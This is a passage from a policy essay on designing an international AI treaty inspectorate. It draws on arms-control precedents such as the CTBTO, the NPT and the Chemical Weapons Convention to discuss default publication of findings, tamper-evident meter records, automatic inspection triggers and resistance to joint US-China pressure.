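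The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states, probably partly because seismic and acoustic data can reveal an explosion but cannot reliably show whether it was nuclear. Staff who report only measurements are also harder to accuse of taking sides. But a government needs experts to reach its own judgement, so the CTBTO supplies software and training, and CTBTO (2026) describes an initiative to enable every signatory to analyse the data. Few governments could interpret readings from an AI cluster, so an AI inspectorate should also publish its analysts' conclusions and leave only the final judgement to states.

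A dispute in 2026 showed why the wording of a finding matters. On February 6 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement that day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test and could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later a Chinese ambassador cited this statement in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

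On February 17 an American official gave the exact time and magnitude of the alleged test, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports. Floyd then disclosed in a second CTBTO (2026) statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. They were too weak for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

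Both of Floyd's statements were accurate, but the first left out the two small events and gave China a stronger defence than the measurements supported. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by always releasing the measurement, the detection limit and the conclusion together.

According to Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a station in Kazakhstan had detected the seismic event, so China could not have withheld the evidence. The comparison with AI is weak here because seismic waves cross borders, while a meter in Kazakhstan cannot measure the power use of a Chinese data centre.

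### When a host state stops transmitting

The CTBTO's stations belong to the states that host them, so a host can switch them off. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile. Russian stations that detect radioactive traces began to go silent on August 10, according to *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan 2019). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that only two of the seven were sending data by August 13.

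Russian officials first blamed network problems. A deputy foreign minister then said sending the data was voluntary, and Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. An expert told DW the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers whether this could have been a coincidence. For illustration, if each of seven stations failed independently on 2% of days, four or more would fail together on only about five days in a million. But a shared network fault could silence several at once, so the odds alone do not prove that Russia acted deliberately.

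The CTBTO could tell everyone that the data were missing, but it could not restore them. An AI treaty should go further by giving the inspectorate ownership of the meters and requiring each meter to store its readings. If a meter stopped transmitting for more than a day, the inspectorate would inform all members and send someone to collect the stored data.

### Leaks and vetoes

The IAEA restricts its regular reports on Iran to governments until the Board agrees to release them, but news agencies often obtain them within hours. Restricting a report can give a state time to correct a violation without public humiliation. A leak removes that benefit and gives the state a grievance against the inspectors. The leaker can also choose which passages to pass on. A short confidential period followed by guaranteed publication would keep most of the benefit of confidentiality.

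A leaked report also lacks official status, which was a problem for the UN's panel of experts on North Korea. The Security Council created the panel in 2009 to monitor sanctions. The panel reported to a committee of all 15 Council members, which needed consensus to publish, so any one member could block publication.

China held up the panel's 2010 report for six months, according to Security Council Report (2011). In January 2011 the panel submitted a special report accusing North Korea of breaching sanctions on its nuclear programme. Charbonneau reported in *China blocks U.N. report on N.Korea nuclear breaches* that China planned to block both the report's publication and its transfer to the full Council. One of the experts who prepared it was Chinese, so having a national on the panel did not make China accept the result.

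The panel's May report was more awkward for China. Reuters obtained a copy, which described regular exchanges of missile technology between North Korea and Iran through a neighbouring country. Diplomats said that country was China, according to the Mail & Guardian's *North Korea, Iran trade missile technology* (2011). The Chinese expert refused to sign the report. AFP's *China downplays UN nuclear report* (2011) records that China's foreign ministry then dismissed the "so-called 'internal UN document'", saying it did not represent the Council's position. Russia was apparently blocking a similar report on Iran at the time, and it also leaked.

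The leaks made the experts' findings public, but the consensus rule let China treat them as unofficial. Publishing by default would have given the findings official status without China's consent.

On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate while the experts were looking into reports that North Korea was arming Russia for its war in Ukraine. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed a month later. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which Russia can more easily dismiss as partisan. A publication rule cannot protect a body that one power can close, so an AI inspectorate would need a mandate that does not expire.

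### A publication rule that nobody can enforce

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the state that investigates a crash to publish its final report, if possible within twelve months. No international body can force the state to do so.

China Eastern Flight 5735 crashed in southern China on March 21, 2022, killing all 132 people on board. By May 2026 China had not published a final report. It had cited national security and rejected a public request for information, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

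Some of the evidence became public because American investigators had helped with the inquiry and kept their own 2022 report. The United States released that report on May 1, 2026, under its freedom of information law, as Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports. The data show that someone in the cockpit moved the fuel switches for both engines to the cutoff position. A former American crash investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the plane began its dive almost immediately afterwards.

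The information came out because another country held a second copy, but this took four years and depended on a law that China did not control. If China had held the only copy, the information might never have come out. Simultaneous distribution would have given every member the data from the start.

Failures to publish like China's are common. An airline industry executive told Lampert (2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*) that investigators publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they examine under the international rules. Some delays have good reasons. The inquiry into the June 2025 Air India crash missed its one-year deadline because an engine examination in the United States was unfinished, according to CNA's *Air India crash report delayed due to unfinished engine examination* (2026).

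An AI treaty should therefore leave out "if possible" without forcing analysts to guess. On the fixed date, the inspectorate would publish what it had measured and list the work still to do. The inspected state should have no part in publishing the findings.

### From a meter reading to a published finding

In the case of the undeclared training run, default publication could work like this:

1. On day 0 the readings pass an alarm level. A computer opens a case and tells all members, who already receive the readings.
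2. By day 10 the analysts register a technical finding, with any dissents.
3. By day 24 the United States submits its comments and any requests to remove secrets.
4. By day 30 the Board may vote to stop publication, if the treaty allows such a vote.
5. On day 30 the Secretariat's records office publishes the finding, the American comments and the dissents, without needing the head's signature.

The countdown to publication starts when the alarm is raised. If it started when the head approved the finding, a frightened head could delay publication indefinitely by asking for more analysis.

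The test-ban treaty contains a similar default for on-site inspections. To start one, 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote in favour. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of that approval. The inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Nobody has yet used this procedure.

On the 35-seat Board from the earlier examples, each power and its allies have ten votes, and 15 members are unaligned. The table shows what would happen to the finding about the American data centre. All thresholds are shares of the full membership.

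| Rule | What it takes to keep the finding secret | If only the American bloc wants secrecy | If both blocs want secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only by consensus | 1 objection | Secret | Secret |
| Publish only if two-thirds vote for it | 12 members withhold support | Secret if two others abstain | Secret |
| Publish only if a majority votes for it | 18 members withhold support | Secret if eight others abstain | Secret |
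| Publish unless a majority votes to stop it | 18 votes | Published unless eight others join | Secret |
| Publish unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 24 votes | Published unless 14 others join | Published unless four others join |
| Publish unless every member votes to stop it | 35 votes | Published unless all 25 others join | Published unless all 15 others join |

The default also changes the effect of abstaining. A nervous government that abstains helps the United States block a finding if publication needs votes in favour, but helps release the finding if secrecy needs them. In the second case, the government can still tell Washington that it did not vote against the United States.

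Requiring consensus to suppress a finding, as the WTO did for Appellate Body rulings, gives the strongest protection. But diplomats usually take consensus to mean that nobody present objects, so silence counts as agreement. The winner of a trade dispute would object to blocking the ruling, but if the United States and China both wanted a finding kept secret, all 15 unaligned members might stay quiet. The treaty should therefore require 35 recorded votes to suppress a finding.

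This rule would let a single hostile state force the release of a mistaken finding. The risk is tolerable if the inspectorate publishes the accused state's reply alongside the finding and corrects errors prominently. But a mistaken finding about a major AI company could still move markets before the inspectorate corrected it.

An approval vote can undo a rule that lets experts' findings stand by default. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that a council of 40 states review the annual report written by the panel's experts. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. But the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. So although changing one sentence would take 27 votes, 14 members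 could block approval of the whole report. Morse and colleagues would partly offset this by letting the panel's working groups publish their own preliminary reports. An inspectorate could avoid the problem by having no approval vote.

### Protecting secrets without hiding the finding

AI findings could expose secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. A rival that obtained a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run the model without paying to develop it. Code and training methods could help competitors catch up, and details of a military data centre could help someone attack it. Even power readings, if detailed enough, might reveal how a developer organises its training. The CTBTO's seismic data are far less sensitive, so it would be reckless to copy its system in full and open AI findings to thousands of potential users.

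Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It is a strong argument against giving all members everything the inspectors see, but a much weaker one against publishing a finding, because readers can learn that an undeclared training run took place without seeing the weights or the code.

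The inspectorate could write each report in three layers. In the public layer, it might state only that an American data centre had performed more than 10^24 FLOP of undeclared training. This would not reveal the number of chips or how efficiently they ran, and it would still be true if the inspectorate's estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP were ten times too high. Member governments would also receive the site's name and hourly average readings. Logs and code would stay in a sealed room at the site, where inspectors could consult them.

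Negotiators should agree in advance on a list of what a state may remove, which could include weights, code, training data, network defences and the layout of military sites. A second list would contain what no one may remove, such as the country, the rule at issue, whether the measurement exceeded the limit, and whether the state had refused access.

The test-ban treaty gives an inspected state too much say over the inspection report. The state has 48 hours to comment on a draft, and the head must adopt the state's proposed changes "wherever possible". A great power could use this clause to soften the text. An AI treaty should let the state delete only items on the agreed list and put its other comments in a separate reply.

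If the inspectorate and the state disagree about a deletion, independent reviewers could decide. The disputed item would stay hidden until then, because nobody can take back a published secret, but the inspectorate would publish the rest on time with a note marking the gap. The security review also needs a deadline, such as the 14 days in the example, because a claim with no expiry date can block publication permanently, as China's national-security claim did in the China Eastern case. If the state missed the deadline, the reviewers would apply the list themselves.

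Confidential computing would leave less to redact, and Harack and colleagues propose doing it in a data centre that rival states have both checked. They think governments could verify compliance with data-centre rules this way within a few years if they made a serious effort.

With any of these methods, reporting a secret military training run reveals that it exists. If the treaty covers military AI, governments must accept that a violation at a military site will become public. If they cannot, they should openly exempt such sites, so that nobody takes the absence of a reported violation as evidence of compliance.

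### Records that reveal tampering

An inspectorate can withhold its data now and still prove later that nobody altered them. It would use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string (256 bits for the common SHA-256 function). Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

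Every hour, the meter would calculate a new string from its latest reading and the previous string:

C(t) = H(C(t−1), x(t), r(t))

Here H is the hash function, x(t) is the reading for hour t, and r(t) is a long, secret random number. The inspectorate would publish only the string C(t). Without r(t) in the hash, a rival who knew the previous string could find the reading by trying every plausible value until the strings matched. Because each string depends on the one before, nobody could change or delete a reading from March without also changing every string published since.

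Auditors who later received the readings and random numbers could recalculate the whole chain. To let an auditor check one reading without seeing the others, the inspectorate could also combine hashes of the readings in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one string was left. An auditor would then need only 14 other strings to confirm that a particular reading was among a year's 8,760 hourly readings.

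A commitment of this kind shows that nobody changed the record after the meter made it. It cannot show that the meter was accurate or force anyone to disclose the reading. A state could also feed the meter false information, for example by routing some power around it.

The idea has some support in China. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights or data. Dong does not speak for the Chinese government, but a method that American and Chinese experts both understand would be easier to negotiate.

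The inspectorate should also keep copies in several countries, so that no single government could seize or destroy the evidence. It could encrypt the sensitive files and divide the key among five countries other than the United States and China, so that any three could unlock them together. The two powers would then have to win over three of the five to leak the files or keep them locked.

### Inspections that start automatically

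Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, which would spare governments from having to accuse a great power, but they leave the calibration to later work. A trigger might be a steady load above 20 megawatts for ten days with no declared training run, or a meter that stops reporting.

A sensitive trigger would produce many false alarms. With 1,000 sites and one check a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would lead to 365 unnecessary visits a year. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would cut that to about 37, but the inspectorate might miss more violations. It would be cheaper to ask the operator for an explanation within 48 hours and send a team only if the answer did not fit the data. Operators who knew the alarm level could stay just below it, so the inspectorate would also need to visit some sites at random.

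The United States and China might try to disable the triggers by having the Board raise the alarm levels. The treaty could require two-thirds of all members to approve any increase, and could delay each increase for six months so that nobody could use it to exempt a training run already under way.

An automatic trigger can send inspectors to a site but cannot make the host state let them in. If the United States turned them away, the inspectorate would have no finding about the training run to publish, though it could still publish the refusal. Inspection reports under the test-ban treaty must describe how much access the host state gave, and an AI treaty should copy this rule. But if both powers refused often enough, "could not determine" might become a routine result that embarrassed neither of them.

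Default publication also fails if the head softens the draft, because the weaker version would still be published on time. For example, the analysts might write that the load "matches a large training run", and the head might change this to "shows some irregularity". To expose such changes, the analysts could register a hash of their first draft before the head saw it, and an auditor could compare the two versions. The test-ban treaty lets inspectors attach differing observations to a report, and a similar rule would give overruled analysts an official way to disagree. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes for people who work on AI projects, and the inspectorate's own staff would need one too.

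Members with the same raw data could also contradict the head, as Canada contradicted its fellow commissioners in Vietnam. But if the head never installed a meter at a suspicious site, members would have no data to analyse and no draft to compare. The treaty would have to specify which sites must have meters and let any member check the list of sites without them.

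## Whether any design survives joint pressure

The protections for the head, the money and the findings all work less well when the United States and China want the same thing. A sceptic could build this into an argument that no design can protect an AI inspectorate:

1. The inspectorate depends on the two powers for access to data centres, for much of its money, and for their continued consent to the treaty.
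2. While they are rivals, each tries to keep the inspectorate out of the other's control, which gives the staff some room to report honestly.
3. When both want the same finding, neither has a reason to protect the staff, and that room disappears.

If this argument is right, the protections fail when other countries most need them, for example when both powers are secretly training AI above the limit. The first premise is plainly true. Research on other international bodies supports the third but casts some doubt on the second.

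### Bodies with several masters

Political scientists call an international body an agent and the states that gave it authority its principals. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of freedom for an agent. Discretion is freedom that the principals grant. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principals' controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion, because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues think they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. An AI treaty could likewise give its inspectors wide discretion but little autonomy.

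In a related theory, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that officials and judges are more independent when overruling them requires the agreement of several "veto players" who want different things. They can then safely make any decision for which no replacement would please every veto player, a set of decisions political scientists call the core. As evidence, Tsebelis cites research showing that Germany's central bank was more independent when different parties controlled the two houses of parliament.

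Terry Moe, another political scientist, criticized the theory. He argued that presidential systems such as the American one produce extremely detailed laws and procedures, which leave officials less freedom than they have in parliamentary systems. An AI treaty could restrict its inspectors in a similar way, since two powers that distrust each other may try to specify every step of an inspection in the text.

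The European Union (EU) offers a longer test. In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, Tsebelis and Garrett trace how the freedom of the EU's court changed with the rules for overruling it. Until 1987 any national government could in practice block new legislation, so rulings were very hard to reverse, and the court greatly extended European law. After 1987 a large majority of governments could pass many laws, and the court's influence over how ordinary laws were interpreted seemed to decline. It kept its freedom to interpret the treaties, which governments could still change only unanimously. Tsebelis and Garrett expected the court's freedom to grow again after 1999, when more laws also needed the European Parliament's consent.

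This pattern fits the theory, but other things changed in those years too. Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz attribute the growing power of European institutions to trade and other cross-border activity, which created a demand for common rules. In *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, they complain that Tsebelis and Garrett misrepresent existing research.

The most relevant statistical evidence comes from the IMF, whose staff design loans that its member states then approve. Copelovitch (2008), in *Master or Servant?*, analysed 197 loans to 47 countries from 1984 to 2003. He measured how much the Fund's five largest shareholders cared about each borrower, using their banks' lending to it and how closely its UN votes matched theirs. He also measured how unevenly these ties were spread among the five.

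Division among the five affected the size of loans only when the five as a group had strong ties to the borrower, and even then it did not simply give the staff more freedom. Loans were smaller when the five had very unequal financial stakes, which suggests that the less interested governments demanded something in return for their support. Loans were larger when the five had unequal political ties, apparently because governments backed each other's favourites in the expectation of similar help later. Copelovitch infers that the staff had more freedom when the large shareholders had little at stake.

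Lending is very different from inspecting, and loan size is only an indirect measure of staff independence, but the study still weakens the sceptic's second premise. The United States and China would care intensely about findings on their own AI companies, so their rivalry might lead them to make deals with each other rather than leave the inspectors alone.

### A scale from 0 to 100

A simple model shows how much the outcome depends on what the two powers want and what the rules let them do. Every possible finding about a data centre has a strictness score from 0 (a complete clearance) to 100 (an unqualified report of a serious violation). Each government has a preferred score and dislikes a finding more the further it is from that score. Suppose the evidence supports a finding of 55.

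One possible rule lets the United States and China replace a finding only if both agree. If the United States prefers a finding of 30 and China prefers 70, any finding from 30 to 70 is safe. A finding of 55 would stand, for example, because a lower number would be worse for China and a higher one would be worse for the United States. A finding of 80 would not stand, since both would rather have 70.

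If the two governments prefer findings of 20 and 25, both would rather have 25 than 55, so they replace the head's finding of 55. Only findings from 20 to 25 are now safe from replacement, so the range open to the head has shrunk from 40 points to five.

If a third group of states must also consent, and it prefers 90, it would reject any number below 55, so the finding would stand. Any other finding from 20 to 90 would also stand. The third group helps only because it wants something stricter than the two powers do, and a group that preferred 22 would add no protection.

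The results change if governments can suppress a finding but not rewrite it. If a suppressed finding is equivalent to a finding of 0, a government that prefers 20 would accept a finding of up to 40, because 40 is no further from 20 than 0 is. A government that prefers 25 would accept up to 50. The table compares three rules.

| Preferred points | All must agree to rewrite | All must agree to suppress; no rewriting | Any one can suppress; no rewriting |
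|---|---|---|---|
| United States 30, China 70 | 30 to 70 stands | Everything stands | 0 to 60 stands |
| United States 20, China 25 | 20 to 25 stands | 0 to 50 stands | 0 to 40 stands |
| The same, with a third group at 90 | 20 to 90 stands | Everything stands | 0 to 40 stands |

When either power alone can suppress a finding, adding a third group does not help, because its consent cannot cancel another state's veto. If the United States wanted a complete clearance for its own data centre, it would suppress any finding above 0. Giving more states a say therefore protects a finding if they must agree to suppress it, but endangers it if they must agree to publish it.

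The table also gives a reason to forbid the Board to edit findings. The two powers will soften a moderately critical report if they can edit it, but if they can only publish or suppress it, they may prefer publishing it to saying nothing.

Real third states would not act as one group. On the 35-seat Board from the earlier examples, the two powers and their allies have 20 votes and need 24 for a two-thirds majority. Suppose eleven of the 15 unaligned members prefer 90 but the other four would settle for 40. Those four would give the blocs the votes to lower any stricter finding to 40. The outcome therefore depends on the fourth most compliant unaligned state. If findings were published by default unless all 35 members voted on the record to stop them, one determined member could ensure publication.

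The model does not account for whether a finding is true. With the third group's support, the head could publish 85 as safely as 55, even though the evidence supports only 55. The model also leaves out the head's character. *More control-less agency slack?*, a study of eight international organisations, argues that their staffs differ in how hard they try to get around governments' controls. A timid head might publish 20 even if the rules allowed a higher figure.

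### Why both powers might want a weak finding

The two governments do not usually act as allies on AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) says each sees the other as the problem. Washington accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. Even so, they have at least three possible motives for joint pressure on a particular finding.

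Secrecy is one interest the two governments share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the tests of hacking ability in Trump's voluntary scheme for AI models will be classified, because publishing the thresholds could reveal American methods. It adds that officials reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the scheme was being set up. China is at least as secretive about its security agencies' work. Each government might therefore oppose a detailed report on its rival, because the next report could describe its own laboratories in the same detail.

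Another motive is mutual tolerance of violations. Suppose the evidence supports findings of 55 about an American data centre and 55 about a Chinese one. Each government wants 0 for itself and 100 for its rival. Each finding is safe on its own because the two powers want opposite things, but they could agree to bring both down to 0. The United States would gain 55 points on its own finding and lose 55 on China's, so the trade would be worthwhile if it cared even slightly more about its own reputation than about embarrassing China. The same is true for China. The inspectorate could make such a deal harder by publishing the findings on different dates, because the power whose finding came out first would then have less reason to help the other.

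The third motive is to control other countries. After the May 2026 summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him approvingly. Asia Society likewise thinks neither power wants third parties to acquire AI that could help them build nuclear or biological weapons.

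This is a sensible aim, but it could lead both powers to demand too strict a finding. If they both wanted a finding of 90 for a third country where the evidence supported only 40, they would push the finding up, and that country would need allies that wanted a lower one. Default publication would not help it much, because the danger would come from what the two powers added to the report.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

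The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In August 1967, while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They had left the article on inspections blank because they could not yet agree on it. The final treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons.

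Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the superpowers' cooperation on nuclear nonproliferation as collusion. They argue that the superpowers had to work together to force some states to comply, but could do so only because most others complied voluntarily as part of a bargain. Their theory is supported by data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join or obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leopoldo Nuti, in an ISSF review, thinks they neglect the wider causes of this cooperation. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's nuclear parity with the United States and its worries about West Germany, but does not dispute that the superpowers cooperated.

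Even together, the United States and the Soviet Union could not dictate every term of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Carnegie Endowment (2017) points out, they had to bargain with the rest of the world as well as each other. Countries without nuclear weapons asked for a commitment to disarmament and got a promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which Gibbons (2021) describes as a "watered down" response. They had more success in limiting the treaty, which the superpowers had wanted to be permanent, to 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats secured a permanent extension in 1995.

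In the model's terms, the countries without nuclear weapons were a third group whose consent was necessary, because the treaty would have been pointless without them. Most countries would have less influence over an AI treaty, because the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and could limit most advanced AI without any other country signing.

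Superpower cooperation can also help inspections. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the whole system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons depended on such cooperation, and that rivalry is now eroding that system. Two powers that agree can make third countries admit inspectors, but they can also exempt themselves from inspection.

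### How great powers exempt themselves

The NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept any inspections. Countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States offered in December 1967 to open its own civilian sites. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and excludes sites of direct national security significance. The United States decides which sites to list and can later remove any of them. The IAEA may choose which listed sites to inspect, but it inspects only a few, since it has little reason to spend its budget looking for a secret weapons programme in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China made similar agreements.

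An AI treaty that copied this system would require inspections in France, Japan and India, but let the United States and China choose which of their data centres to open to inspectors. Even if every protection for the inspectorate's head and findings worked, nobody would learn about a secret training run in either country. The two powers can therefore do the most damage before the inspectorate exists, when they write the rules on where it may go.

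The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies equally to all its members and allows no reservations to its articles, but the United States added exceptions anyway. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions, one of which forbade inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A 1998 law repeated that ban and allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used this power to block one would violate the convention. No member requested a challenge inspection in at least the first 25 years, so this conflict went untested during that time.

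The convention remains useful in the United States despite these exceptions. International inspectors visit American chemical plants and watched the country destroy its declared chemical weapons, a task it finished in 2023. A government may accept far more inspection if it knows it can refuse in an extreme case. This is a reason to include a narrow security exception in an AI treaty, as long as the government has to use it openly, one site at a time, and the inspectorate publishes each use. A secret list of exempt sites would be much worse, because other countries would not know how much the inspectors had missed.

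### What other states could do

If the protection of a finding depends on third states, it depends on what they can do when the United States and China ignore them. Their best leverage is over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes into AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools used in chipmaking. Scher and colleagues have this kind of leverage in mind when they suggest that other states might join the council of their proposed coalition.

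These countries could agree in the treaty to stop supplying any power that shuts out inspectors. The threat would have some force, since chip factories need regular parts and repairs. But it would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running for years. It would also be weaker against China, which the Dutch government already prevents from buying ASML's most advanced machines. And ASML relies on American parts, including light sources made in California, so Washington could respond to an embargo by withholding them.

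The Netherlands had such a contest with China in 2025. In September the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and car makers around the world warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A country that confronted the United States and China together would have no country of comparable size to turn to. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also all depend on American military protection.

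Hosting the headquarters is less risky. In 1988 the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to speak at the UN in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI inspectorate based in a third country would be safer from such refusals, and the host could give its staff legal immunity and a place to store records. But the host could not get inspectors into sites in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

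Third states can also replace missing contributions, as the funding rules already provide, and publish what they can observe themselves. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Data centres give off no comparable signal, but South Korea could publish how much AI memory its companies sell to each country, and other governments could add satellite images and electricity data. They could then estimate how many chips each power had, though not whether it was using them for training.

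### Treaties without the great powers

Middle-sized countries have sometimes made treaties without the major powers. In 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, China and Russia did not. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States limited its own use of them for years even though it never joined. But the president could change that policy at any time, and in 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine. In 2025 five European members that border Russia announced that they would leave the treaty.

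The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has achieved less than the landmine ban. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so its members have no warheads to inspect. Landmines were easier to ban because many countries owned them and could give them up without waiting for the great powers. AI computing power is much more like nuclear weapons in this respect. A coalition without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, though it could also inspect any data centres that American and Chinese companies built on its members' territory.

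Other states have also tried to keep an agreement going after a great power left. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, but the other parties, including China and Russia, continued to support the deal. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as American sanctions intensified. European governments set up a company to help Iran trade despite the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023. They kept the inspections going for a time but could not replace the benefits that had persuaded Iran to accept them.

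### Four joint attacks on a well-protected inspectorate

An AI inspectorate with all the protections described so far would have a head from a third country who serves one long term. The members could dismiss the head only if an independent panel had found serious misconduct and two-thirds of all members agreed. The United States and China would each pay at most 10% of the $200 million budget, and the reserve would hold $180 million. Findings would become public after 30 days unless all 35 Board members voted to withhold them.

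The inspectorate then finds from its meters that both powers have carried out large training runs above the limit. The United States and China decide together to suppress these findings and prevent further ones. They have four main ways to attack the inspectorate.

To remove the head, the blocs need four more votes and a finding of misconduct. They might buy the votes, but they cannot dismiss the head if the panel is honest. Even a successful dismissal would come too late to stop the findings, which the records office publishes on day 30 without the head's signature. The powers might do better with financial sanctions. The inspectorate could avoid American sanctions by using a bank that does little American business, but if both powers imposed sanctions, it would struggle to find a large bank that could afford to lose both markets.

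If the United States and China withheld their contributions, the reserve would cover the gap for four and a half years. After that, the other members would have to pay 25% more or accept a budget one-fifth smaller. A determined government could wait that long, but withholding money would be a slow and very visible way to stop a finding due in 30 days.

**Refusing access** would hurt the inspectorate much sooner. In the earlier example, a 40-megawatt data centre could run about 28,000 H100 chips. At the same 40% efficiency, they would perform about 1.1 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in about 25 hours. If the host state expelled the inspectors and switched off the meters on Monday morning, by Tuesday afternoon the inspectorate could no longer be sure that the site was within the limit. It could publish the refusal and estimate the most computing the site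 could have done, but it could not say what the chips had been doing.

The powers might also avoid an open refusal by delaying visas or claiming safety problems at every site. The treaty could count any delay longer than three days as a refusal and require the inspectorate to announce it. After 30 days without access, the inspectorate should have to state that it can no longer tell whether the country is complying with the limits, so that no one mistakes its silence for approval.

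No rule can prevent a country from leaving the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice, and the INF Treaty on missiles required six, which the United States gave before it left in 2019. An AI treaty could require a year's notice and continued inspections during that year, but a government that had decided to leave might refuse to let inspectors in. If both powers left, the inspectorate would keep its records and its remaining members but have very little of importance to inspect.

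| Joint action | Can it stop the findings due on day 30? | Can it stop later findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the head | No | Only if the next head is more compliant |
| Cutting off the money | No | Not for several years, and then only some |
| Refusing access | No | Yes, except findings of refusal |
| Leaving the treaty | No | Yes, for the states that leave |

None of the four attacks stops findings that the inspectors have already registered. This holds only if the inspectorate collected the data before the powers realised the danger. If both powers planned to cheat, they would probably shut out the inspectors first or choose a site without meters.

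A quieter method would be to amend the treaty. The two powers could propose exempting all military data centres and offer the other members something they wanted, such as cheap access to AI. The amendment would be legal, so the inspectorate could not report it as a violation. An AI treaty should therefore make amendments that reduce inspections at least as hard to adopt as a decision to remove the head. Such amendments should take effect only after a year and should not apply retroactively.

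### Three ways to respond to the sceptic

Anyone who accepts that joint refusal would defeat the inspectorate can still draw different conclusions about what to build.

Governments could accept that the United States and China will control the inspectorate, as the MIRI draft does. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when voting rules do not match the distribution of power, so a treaty that gives the two powers little control may never get their signatures. Joint control might also be enough if the main aim is to stop third countries from building dangerous AI, or if the two powers remain hostile enough to expose each other. But the two powers could agree to bury any finding that embarrassed both, and other countries might not know it existed. Smaller countries would be accepting limits on their own AI in return for a promise they could not check.

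The two powers could instead inspect each other, as in whole-lab inspection. This requires less trust in an outside body and could start sooner, but it relies even more on rivalry, because neither government would have to tell anyone what its inspectors found. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the powers are ready even for this. They oppose a binding treaty and recommend regular exchanges between technical experts, with any limits on AI to come only after the powers have gradually built trust. That is probably about what the two governments would accept today, but it would not let them, or anyone else, verify that either was keeping a limit.

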